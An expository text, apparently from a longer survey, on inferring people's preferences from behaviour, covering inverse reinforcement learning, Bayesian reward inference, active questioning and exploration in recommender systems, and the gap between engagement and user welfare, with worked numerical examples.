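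Someone who knows a person's reward function can work out what that person would want in a new situation, whereas copying the person's behaviour works only in situations like those on record. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare research on inferring reward functions with a branch of econometrics that has similar aims. In one of their examples, Denmark's very high tax on new cars had varied too little for anyone to predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour. Economists instead estimated what car owners wanted and computed how they would respond. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million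 parameters. Its recommendations improved overall route quality by 16–24%.

### Probabilities over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), objected to inferring a single reward function. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state. From there, it stays with probability 0.4 or moves to a second or third state with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value the first state for its own sake, or go there for the chance of reaching the second or the third. The behaviour fits all three explanations, so Ramachandran and Amir kept a posterior distribution over reward functions.

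They used the noisy-choice rule, with the long-run value of an action in place of the utility of an option:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a, R)).

Here Q* is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α plays the same role as β in the earlier formula. They assumed that the agent doesn't try actions just to see what happens, and that the way it chooses actions stays the same over time. Under these assumptions, the probability of the observed actions is the product of their separate probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior.

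A single repeated choice shows how the evidence builds up. A user chooses between x and y. If she is type A, x is better than y by 1, and if she is type B, y is better than x by 0.5. Both types are equally likely at first, and β is 1. A type A user then picks x with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and a type B user picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.38. After one choice of x,

P(A | x) = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38) = 0.66.

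A second choice of x raises the probability to 0.79 and a third to 0.88.

A system should choose x for her with or without these three observations, because x already had an expected advantage of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 before them. If her first choice had been y, the probability of type A would have fallen to 0.30 and the expected advantage of x to −0.05, so the system should have switched to y. The results depend heavily on β. With β at 0.1, three choices of x raise the probability of type A only to 0.56, and with β at 5 a single choice raises it to 0.93.

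Ramachandran and Amir proved that the earlier result about mean utilities also holds for plans with many steps. A system that can't learn more about the person on the way does best on average if it plans as if the posterior mean of the reward function were the true one. For any fixed way of behaving, the expected total is

V = Σ w(s) · R(s),

where w(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits counting less. This is linear in the rewards, just as expected utility is linear in the utilities.

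The posterior mean can differ a good deal from the most probable reward function. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable function under a prior in which most states probably bring little reward, provided the observed behaviour is complete and optimal. When the posterior has several peaks, as it might for the agent that keeps returning to one state, the most probable function captures only one of the explanations.

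Computing the posterior exactly is difficult, so their program takes a random walk through the possible reward functions and averages those it visits. They compared it with Ng and Russell's algorithm on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Both programs used the behaviour of two kinds of simulated agent, one that had stopped learning before its behaviour was optimal and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards, and plans based on them lost less of the reward the agents valued. Neither agent's errors exactly followed the noisy-choice rule, so the method can tolerate some error in its model of behaviour. But both agents were roughly competent, and the test included no systematic human bias.

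### What an observer cannot tell from behaviour

Watching someone in many environments removes some of the ambiguity, and so does watching her decide under uncertainty, as *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues. If guilt were always certain, jurors who feared wrongful convictions and jurors who feared wrongful acquittals would return the same verdicts. But if a juror convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 90%, then at 90% she considers 0.1 times the harm of a wrongful conviction equal to 0.9 times the harm of a wrongful acquittal, so she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad. The standard gamble also infers utilities from the probability at which someone's choice changes.

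Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no amount of behavioural data removes. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns her wants into actions, with its biases and mistakes. The observer sees only her behaviour, p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every state.

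For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. If the traveller always books Bangkok, she may like Bangkok and plan well, she may dislike it and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing in particular and book it regardless.

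A wrong guess about the reward function can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a system does while it doesn't know the reward function, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argued that it doesn't help. Their argument runs as follows:

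1. Any explanation (p, R) yields the behaviour with a little extra code that applies p to R. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into an absurd explanation. One has a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere. Another has a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does. These are close to the shortest explanations possible.
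3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, also takes very little code. The explanation in which she wants the opposite of everything is about as simple as the true one.
4. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the explanation longer than the absurd ones.

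The fourth step is weaker than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it by noting that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, need only short programs. But the practical conclusion needs only the first three steps. Even if the true explanation were quite short, simplicity would not distinguish it from the absurd ones or from its own mirror image.

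Asking the person what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### What modest assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann still thought inference might be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a program with a minimal set of such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

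Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built particular human failings into Bayesian inference, such as giving far too much weight to the present. For example, a person might value a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Cake is worth 6 to her when she eats it, and skipping it brings a benefit worth 10, but a day later. In front of the cake shop, she compares 6 with 10/2 = 5 and buys the cake. A day earlier, she compares 6/2 = 3 with 10/3 ≈ 3.3 and plans to skip it. She may therefore take a detour to avoid the shop, yet buy cake whenever she finds herself outside it.

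The noisy-choice rule without this bias would count every purchase as evidence that she values cake more than the benefit of skipping it, and would count the detours as errors. A program that allows for the bias can explain both with one set of values. But with data on only the purchases, it could not have distinguished her from someone who simply loves cake.

Deliberately changing the situation can provide the missing evidence. In the example of types A and B, suppose a type A user fills in a booking form that preselects y, and she picks x in three bookings out of ten. A program that set β to 1 and ignored the preselection would calculate a 2% probability that she is type A. If its model added 1.85 to the preselected option's utility, the same ten choices would give a probability of 86%.

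The program can't infer the size of the bonus from these bookings. A user with a gap of +1 and a bonus of 1.85 for y picks x 30% of the time, and so does a user who prefers y by 0.85 and ignores the preselection. But if the form preselects x instead, the first user will pick x about 95% of the time, while the second will still pick it 30% of the time. To tell them apart, the program only has to assume that preselection adds the same bonus to whichever option it favours. This test can't rule out the mirror-image explanation, that the user wants the opposite and reliably chooses badly. Ruling that out requires assuming that people tend to choose what they want, which hardly anyone would dispute. Disputes about milder biases are harder to settle because both explanations sound plausible.

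*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning about people's errors from tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. A program can use behaviour on those tasks to fit a model of the errors, or learn to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This replaces a theory of human error with data, but it assumes that people make similar mistakes when the researcher doesn't know what they want. Someone who plays a game with a known score may make different mistakes when she chooses a medical treatment.

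### Attitudes to risk

Standard inverse reinforcement learning adds up a person's rewards and assumes that she maximises the expected total. Many people also care about how widely the total might vary. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore describe a person with two functions. A reward function r represents the task, and a utility function U represents how she values different totals, so that she maximises the expected value of

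U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H),

where H is the number of steps. If U is a straight line, she cares only about the expected total. If it flattens out as the total rises, she avoids risk, and if it gets steeper, she seeks it. When nothing in the environment is random, U has no effect on her behaviour, so it can't be inferred there.

A person's choice can depend on what she has already earned. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, someone can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble if they already have €1,000 from an earlier step, and the safe €50 if they have nothing. In a model where choices depend only on the current state, these are the same situation, so the person appears inconsistent.

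Even when the observer knows the rewards exactly, behaviour only partly determines U. If U(€0) = 0 and U(€150) = 1, and she takes the €50 over an even chance of €150, then in Lazzati and Metelli's model U(€50) is at least 0.5. Under a model without risk aversion, her choice would be a mistake, since the gamble is worth €75 on average. Values of 0.6 and 0.8 for U(€50) both fit her choice, but if the chance of €150 rises to 70%, she would take the gamble if the value is 0.6 and keep the €50 if it is 0.8.

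Lazzati and Metelli proved in general that a utility function which fits behaviour in one environment can predict the wrong behaviour in another. Observing behaviour in several environments reduces the problem. They gave two algorithms with guarantees for limited data, but tested them only in small proof-of-concept experiments. They did not solve the hardest case, where the observer must infer both the rewards and the attitude to risk at once.

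### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Several recent papers examine what a program learns when people don't behave as it assumes. The mildest case is when the program assumes the wrong noise level. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this only rescales the inferred rewards. If a user's true β is 2 and the program assumes 1, it will infer gaps twice as large as the real ones. The paper also shows that the expert's behaviour falls short of the program's standard of optimality by an amount that grows with the square of the mismatch. Roughly, then, small mismatches do little harm.

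Doubling the gaps between her utilities doesn't change which option is best for her, but it matters when the program weighs those utilities against something with a fixed size. A program that compares the value of a question with the trouble of answering it would ask too many questions, because every possible gain would look twice as large. If it pooled the utilities of several users, it would give the most weight to the user who chose most consistently.

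A systematic bias does more damage, since it can reverse the order of the options, as with the cake and the booking form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward inferred under a wrong model of behaviour is still well defined but may not be the person's own. More data then makes the estimate more precise but no closer to what she wants. Keeping a posterior over her utilities doesn't protect her either, because it is calculated on the assumption that the noisy-choice rule is correct. In the booking example, ten more choices in the same proportions would reduce the probability of type A from 2% to about 0.04%, although she is type A.

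The same rule can also describe two different kinds of people. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians usually attribute the randomness to reasons that the person can see and the observer can't, such as a driver's wish to stop at a bakery off the fastest road. On this reading, she always chooses what is best for her at the time. Others attribute the randomness to error. Suppose x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and β is 1, so she picks x 73% of the time. If she picks y by mistake, she gets 0.73 on average by choosing for herself, and a system that always picked x for her would raise this to 1. If she instead has hidden reasons, whose values average zero for each option and follow the Gumbel distribution, she gets ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31 on average by choosing for herself, and the same system would reduce this to 1.

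## Recommenders that ask, explore or abstain

Pennock and colleagues suggested in their paper on personality diagnosis that a collaborative filter could use the value of information to decide which ratings to ask a user for, but they gave no method. Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin developed one in *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2003). They judged a question by how much it would improve the recommendation, so a more accurate prediction had no value if the user would get the same film anyway.

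### Questions that change the recommendation

Boutilier and colleagues treated a user's rating of a film as its utility. A system that can't ask anything recommends the film with the highest mean rating, so its expected result is

V(P) = max over j of Σ_r r · P(R_j = r),

where P is the system's current set of probabilities for this user, R_j is her rating of film j, and r runs over the possible ratings. If the system first asks her to rate film q, the expected improvement is

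EVOI(q) = Σ_r P(R_q = r) · V(P_r) − V(P),

where P_r is the updated set of probabilities after she gives q a rating of r. This is the value of information from the prenatal program, with a rating as the answer.

Suppose a subscriber can always fall back on a series that is worth 3.5 to her. Series X is equally likely to be worth 5 or 1, and series Y is worth 3. X also averages 3, so a system that can't ask anything leaves her with the fallback. If she could try X first, perhaps through a trailer, she would watch it half the time and return to the fallback otherwise. Her expected value would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.25, which is 0.75 more than the fallback, so the trailer is worth 0.75. A trailer for Y is worth nothing because she would still choose the fallback.

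Unlike this example, the paper's formula drops film q from the candidates once the user has rated it, so any gain must come from what her rating implies about other films. If her opinion of an older series would settle whether X is worth 5 or 1, asking about that series is also worth 0.75.

Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on the EachMovie ratings. They kept users who had rated at least 75 films and films with at least 126 ratings, which left 5,831 users and 1,003 films. Their main model sorts films into 12 types and estimates which of four attitudes a user has towards each type. They trained it on 4,831 users and tested it on the other 1,000. For each test user, they gave the model between one and ten ratings and hid the rest. The loss was the user's rating of her favourite hidden film minus her rating of the film the model recommended. They then gave the model the answer to one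 question and measured how far the loss fell.

Questions chosen by value of information reduced the loss significantly more than random ones, especially when the system knew only a few ratings. A third strategy, which other researchers had proposed for new users, was to ask about the films whose ratings had the highest entropy across the whole population. It did no better than random questions.

In the subscriber's case, suppose series Z is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3 to her. Z's entropy is 1.58 bits and X's is 1 bit, so a system that chooses questions by entropy asks about Z. She still gets the fallback whatever she answers, unless her answer also reveals something about X.

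The data limited the test. The researchers could ask only about films that a user had rated, whereas a real user may not have seen the film. When they tested with more known ratings, they added ratings from a fixed sequence instead of the answers to the questions the system had chosen. The test therefore measures the benefit of single questions and can't show how a whole conversation would go.

Choosing a question also took a lot of computation. With about 1,000 possible questions, six possible answers to each and about 1,000 films, the program would have to recompute roughly six million predictions while the user waited. Boutilier and colleagues therefore calculated in advance the most that each answer could move each film's mean rating for any user, so the program could skip films that could not overtake the current favourite. They also tried restricting the questions to a varied selection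 of films. The results with 406 films were close to those for the full set, while the results with 215 were worse but still better than with random questions.

### Why the top of the list disappoints

A recommender that asks nothing and picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to overrate its pick, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose 100 series are all worth 3 to the subscriber, and the system's estimates are right on average but have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will average about 4.25, because the largest of 100 such errors is typically 2.5 standard deviations above zero. With 10,000 series, the highest estimate would average about 4.9.

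The subscriber has a fallback worth 3.5. Among 100 series, the system will almost certainly find one with an estimate above 3.5 and recommend it, which will leave her 0.5 worse off than with her fallback.

The remedy is shrinkage, the same pull towards the average that Chajewska and Koller used to correct noisy answers:

corrected estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m).

Here m is the average worth of the series, s is the standard deviation of their true worths, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example s is 0, so every corrected estimate is 3 and the system rightly leaves her with the fallback. If s were 0.5, the same as e, the highest raw estimate would average about 4.77. The correction would halve its distance from 3 and give 3.89. That would be the average true worth of the series at the top of the list, so the system would be right to recommend it.

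If the worth of each series and the error in its raw estimate are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is the posterior mean. This is the average worth of all series with that raw estimate, so picking the series with the highest corrected estimate doesn't bias it.

Shrinkage can change the order of the list only when the errors differ in size. Suppose an obscure series has an estimate of 4.6 with an error of 1, and a popular one has an estimate of 4.2 with an error of 0.25. If m is 3 and s is 0.5, the corrected estimates are 3.32 and 3.96, and the popular series moves ahead. This addresses the problem McLaughlin and Herlocker had with obscure films at the top of their lists. The penalty on extreme values in matrix factorisation has a similar effect, so a system can get much of this benefit while storing only one number per prediction.

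### Asking about a million items

A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs that a system could ask a user to compare. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Ivan Vendrov and colleagues at Google Research present a way to search these pairs. They describe each item by a list of numbers, as matrix factorisation does, and assume that a user's utility for an item is a weighted sum of those numbers. The system represents its uncertainty about the weights by a sample of possible users.

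The search for a question has three steps:

1. Treat the two items in the question as points that can move anywhere in the space of possible items, including places where no real item exists.
2. Move them step by step in whatever direction most increases the value of the question.
3. For each of the two possible answers, find the real item that the system would recommend after hearing it, and ask the user to compare those two items.

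The last step relies on an earlier theorem by Paolo Viappiani and Boutilier. If users answer without error, a question never becomes less valuable when each item in it is replaced with the best recommendation for a user who picks that item. The question can lose value if answers follow the noisy-choice rule, but only up to a known limit.

Vendrov and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on 1,682 films from MovieLens. The average utility loss began at just under 0.3, and their best method reduced it to 0.03 with six questions about pairs of films. A much simpler method, which draws two possible users at random from the system's sample and asks about their favourite films, needed five. Searching every pair for the most valuable next question reduced the loss fastest over the first two questions but also needed six to reach 0.03, probably because it looks only one question ahead.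 When the user could choose among five films at a time, the leading methods needed three or four questions.

The new method is more useful for large catalogues. With a million books, 500 possible users and five books per question, it found a question in 1 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the version. A standard method that builds the question one item at a time took 17.6 seconds. But on a catalogue of 200,000 books, the new method's questions were clearly worse until the researchers started the search from the favourites of randomly drawn users.

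The simulated users came from the system's own prior and answered according to its own noisy-choice rule, so the results show that the search works but not how well the questions would suit real people. A person may be unable to compare two films she hasn't seen, so Vendrov and colleagues also designed questions about a few attributes, such as comedy versus drama.

### Recommending in order to learn

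Most recommenders ask few questions and learn from how people react to what they show. Without a trailer for X, the subscriber has to watch X itself to find out whether she likes it. The first viewing is worth 3 on average, 0.5 less than the fallback. Each later occasion is then worth an average of 0.75 more than the fallback, because she returns to X only if it is worth 5. Trying X is therefore worthwhile even if she will come back only once. A system that always picks the option with the highest expected value for the current occasion would never try X.

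Upper confidence bound methods (UCB) encourage such trials by adding a bonus for uncertainty. They recommend the item with the highest value of

mean + c × standard deviation,

where c controls how much the system explores. X has a standard deviation of 2, so with c = 0.5 its score is 4 and it beats the fallback. With c = 0.2 its score is 3.4, and the system never tries it. Y gets no bonus because its worth is certain.

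Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, instead draws a value for each item at random from its current probabilities and recommends the item with the highest draw. X's draw is 5 half the time, so the system recommends X half the time until it has seen her reaction.

Both methods explore less as they learn, whereas a system that recommends a random item a fixed share of the time keeps incurring losses from exploration indefinitely. Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Epinet for Content Cold Start* that, in simple problems, such a system's total loss grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, while the total loss from the other two methods grows only with the square root of that number. If the number of recommendations rises a hundredfold, the random system's loss also rises a hundredfold, while the loss from the other two rises only tenfold.

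### Live experiments

Google uses Thompson sampling to choose thumbnails for short videos whose creators haven't supplied one, as Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*. Each video has fewer than ten candidate frames. The system represents uncertainty about each frame's success rate with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. After y successes in n showings, the parameters become α + y and β + n − y, so each update takes only two additions.

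Thompson sampling raised "satisfied" click-through by 1.72% and satisfied engagement by 3.23% compared with always showing a frame from the middle of the video. Both measures account for long viewing and responses such as likes. Exploring by picking candidate frames at random, without using what the system had learned, lowered satisfied click-through by 0.86% against the same baseline.

Han and colleagues decided against UCB because data about viewers' reactions arrive late. UCB picks the same frame for every viewer until new data come in, so if many viewers arrived at once, they would all see that frame. Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each viewer, so different viewers can still see different frames during the delay.

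Late data make the choice of prior important too. Roblox, a gaming platform, also uses Thompson sampling to choose thumbnails, and its data arrive three to seven hours late. A common default prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the best existing thumbnail succeeds 3% of the time, a new one's draw will beat it about 97% of the time, so an untested thumbnail could take nearly all the traffic for hours. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a prior under which the new thumbnail's draw beats the current best's with a chosen probability, such as 3% or 10%.

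In a 20-day test, the rate at which people went on to play a game for a reasonable time rose by about 0.2% with both the 3% and the 10% setting. The share of showings that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 52.1% with the 3% setting and to 50.6% with the 10% setting. The old system discarded all its data whenever a new thumbnail arrived, so some of the gain may come from keeping that data. Roblox adopted the 10% setting, partly because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and might think their new thumbnails were being neglected.

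These thumbnail systems learn what works for viewers in general. Matching videos to individual viewers requires large neural networks, for which an exact posterior is impractical to compute. One approximation trains many copies of the network and treats their disagreement as uncertainty, but Jeon and colleagues say this typically needs about 100 copies, far too many for a system the size of Facebook's. They instead added a small network called an epinet, which takes a few random numbers as an extra input. Different random numbers give different predictions, and the spread of those predictions represents the system's uncertainty. Drawing new numbers for each request approximates Thompson sampling.

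Jeon and colleagues tested the epinet on Facebook Reels for five days, with about 12 million users in each group, and looked at videos with fewer than 10,000 showings. The epinet increased showings of these videos by 17%. Likes per showing also rose, most for the videos with the fewest showings, and more viewers watched to the end. The comparison system kept only a point estimate, but it also lacked the layers added along with the epinet. Better predictions from those layers may account for part of the improvement.

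### Who benefits from exploration

In ordinary experiments, exploration often appears to have no effect on engagement or to reduce it, according to Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. Viewers in the test group sit through untried videos, but the system can then show the good ones to the comparison group too. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the viewers, so that 5% of viewers explored only 5% of the videos. Over three months, reserving some places for new and little-seen videos increased the number that later became popular without further help by about 50%.

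In a separate four-week experiment, they hid random parts of the catalogue from some viewers. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more. They inferred that exploration benefits viewers in the long run by enlarging the catalogue. This is plausible, but it relies on combining the results of two experiments. They also noted that the benefit might level off once the catalogue is large enough.

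Dividing the catalogue also changes what viewers watch. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) compares viewers who had access to posts from a small share of creators with viewers who had access to posts from 70% of creators. Those with the smaller supply completed 19.0% fewer of the new posts and turned slightly more to established ones. In a test like that of Su and colleagues, both groups have a limited supply, so comparing them is still fair, but the effect may differ in size when everyone can see the whole catalogue.

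Su and colleagues also ran a six-week test of Thompson sampling in the network that ranks videos. Viewers responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. The system's uncertainty was greatest for new and unpopular videos and hardly depended on how active the viewer was, so the system was mostly learning about videos. The prenatal program, by contrast, asked questions to learn about the woman it was advising.

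Asking and exploring differ in who benefits. A woman who answers a recommender's question about miscarriage gets better advice herself. A viewer who sits through a dull new video mainly spares later viewers from it, and she gains only if other people's trials have done the same for her. Recommendations can therefore improve on average across a platform while the people who see new material first are worse off.

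### Declining to recommend

A recommender can also hold an item back. For a single evening, a system that can't ask the subscriber anything should recommend neither X nor Y, because both average 3 and she already has something worth 3.5. If X were worth 5 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, it would still be uncertain, but the system should recommend it because its average would be 4.2. A rule that recommends only what she is 90% certain to enjoy would leave her with the option worth 3.5, and she would lose 0.7 on average.

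Such a rule makes more sense if a bad recommendation does damage that the rating doesn't capture, such as making her distrust the service. If that damage lowers the value of a bad evening from 1 to −3, the average becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3) = 3.4, and the system should hold X back. But it is better to include the damage in the utility function, because a fixed confidence threshold will be too high for some choices and too low for others.

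Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, tested a way of holding back new videos on a large short-video service. Their system estimates the share of showings that satisfy viewers by

μ = (α₀ + N₊) / (α₀ + β₀ + N),

where N is the number of showings, N₊ is the number that satisfied the viewer, and α₀ and β₀ describe the prior. This is shrinkage in another form. With α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 8, a video that satisfied three of its first four viewers gets an estimate of 36%, compared with a raw rate of 75%. After 300 successes in 400 showings, the estimate is 74%.

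The system withholds the video from a viewer if her predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below μ. If μ is 30% and the evidence, counting the prior, amounts to 100 showings, the cut-off is about 21%. With 10,000 showings it rises to about 29%, so the rule becomes stricter as the system learns more about the video.

In the live test, showings of new videos fell by 20%, while the number of videos that the main system could recommend grew by 10%. The two measures of satisfaction with new videos rose by 50% and 40%. The system showed new videos less often to people outside their likely audience.

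But the rule compares a viewer's chance of liking a video with that of the video's other viewers, not with her chance of liking other videos. Suppose a video satisfies 30% of its viewers, she has a 20% chance of liking it, and she has a 15% chance of liking anything else available. With a cut-off at 21%, the system withholds the best video it has for her. Wang and colleagues designed the rule to find good audiences for new videos rather than the best video for each viewer.

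Abstaining also loses information. A system that never recommends X because of its average will never learn that this subscriber would have loved it.

### When a best guess is good enough

Designers have practical reasons to store a single estimate and act on it. Computation was once the most pressing. It still matters when a system must choose the best of billions of possible questions, but it matters less for exploration. Han and colleagues found that Thompson sampling added no significant computation or delay. Su and colleagues limited the computation by inverting a matrix, the demanding part of their calculation, once per training run instead of once per observation.

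Delays can make learning a user's preferences less worthwhile. A three-second wait while the system computes a question may be acceptable to someone choosing a car, but not to someone flicking through short videos. If reactions take hours to reach the system, it keeps showing poor items long after viewers have rejected them.

Questions and untried recommendations may both annoy users. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) reports that in tests on recorded data, usefulness often levelled off or fell as exploration increased. On data from the music service Last.fm, one matrix factorisation model got steadily worse at predicting what people would choose next. Such tests are biased against exploration, though, because they don't count music that someone would have enjoyed but never came across. They are better evidence that exploration has a short-term drawback than that it has no long-term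 benefit.

The best argument for a point estimate is that the system may already know enough about the user. Suppose her fallback is worth 3.5, and the system's estimate for a certain kind of series has a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Learning the true value would be worth about 0.12 on average. If each rating she gives to a series of that kind has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean stays at 3.3, the value of learning the truth falls to 0.035 after ten ratings and to less than 0.001 after 100. By then, almost any question would take more effort than its answer is worth.

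This holds for a regular user choosing among familiar things if the estimate is properly shrunk and her tastes are stable, but not for a new user or one whose past choices all came from a narrow list. A long history is also little help in judging a video uploaded an hour ago, which is why the uncertainty Su and colleagues measured was about as high for their most active viewers as for everyone else.

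## Clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want

A video service tracks what its viewers click, how long they watch and when they leave, and it usually treats more clicking and watching (engagement) as a sign that they like what they get. Yet many people regret the time they spend this way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites experiments in which people who stayed off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. The paper compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have hoped the host would take them away. A platform can misread its users in the same way, even if its only goal is their welfare.

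### Two selves sharing one decision

Kleinberg and colleagues model a viewer as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, who share the decision to keep watching. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the viewer moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's utility as the viewer's.

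An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is still interested, and after each item there is a probability q that it still is. W is the worth of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes. Her utility from a visit then has two parts:

1. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each.
2. Once it has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. She therefore watches another p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to her and each use up time worth W.

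Adding these together gives

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero. A higher p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, makes the visit longer and her utility lower. With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.5, the figures are:

| p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
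| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 3.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform kept raising p, her visits would grow longer until she abruptly quit. If it instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.6, her visits would also grow longer, to 2.5 items, but her utility would rise to 2.5. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which of these changes it has made.

Moreish content can still be good for her if it is also better. Suppose v = 2 + 2p. At p = 0.5 she watches three items and gets a utility of 3, up from 2 at p = 0. At p = 0.8 she watches six items but gets a utility of only 1.2, and a little above p = 0.84 she quits. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only up to p = 0.5.

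Engagement can mislead even when the user's impulsive self plays no part. A repair video worth 4 that solves her problem leaves her with a utility of 3. A series of videos worth 1.5 each, which takes four videos on average to solve the same problem, leaves her with a utility of 2 but produces four times the viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in their model, if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than some alternative, it is either more moreish than that alternative or holds her interest for longer with items of lower value.

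They also proved that maximising engagement does little harm when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If p never exceeds a, and every item's average value is within b of v₀, the user loses at most

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a),

where T is the number of items she would watch if the platform chose what is best for her. With a = 0.05, b = 0.02, v₀ = 2 and T = 4, the loss is at most 0.27, from a utility of about 4.

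A platform could survey people after visits of different lengths to find out which kind of content it has. If p and q are both 0.5 and v is 1.8, a visit of one item is worth 0.8 on average and a visit of ten items is worth −0.1, so satisfaction falls as visits get longer. If v were 3, satisfaction would rise with visit length. The platform could also test this with break reminders, since people who leave as soon as one appears were probably staying on impulse.

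Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their theoretical model to data. It shows that a well-meaning platform could harm its users by maximising engagement, but not how often that happens.

### Asking Twitter users about their tweets

Twitter, now called X, provides some of the most direct field evidence. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). One set held the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

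Overall, users rated tweets from the engagement ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent and users' ratings therefore conflict for political tweets. For tweets in general, both favor the engagement ranking, though the ratings favor it only slightly.

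The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the selected tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

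These feeds are a simulation based on field data, since nobody scrolled through them. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained any.

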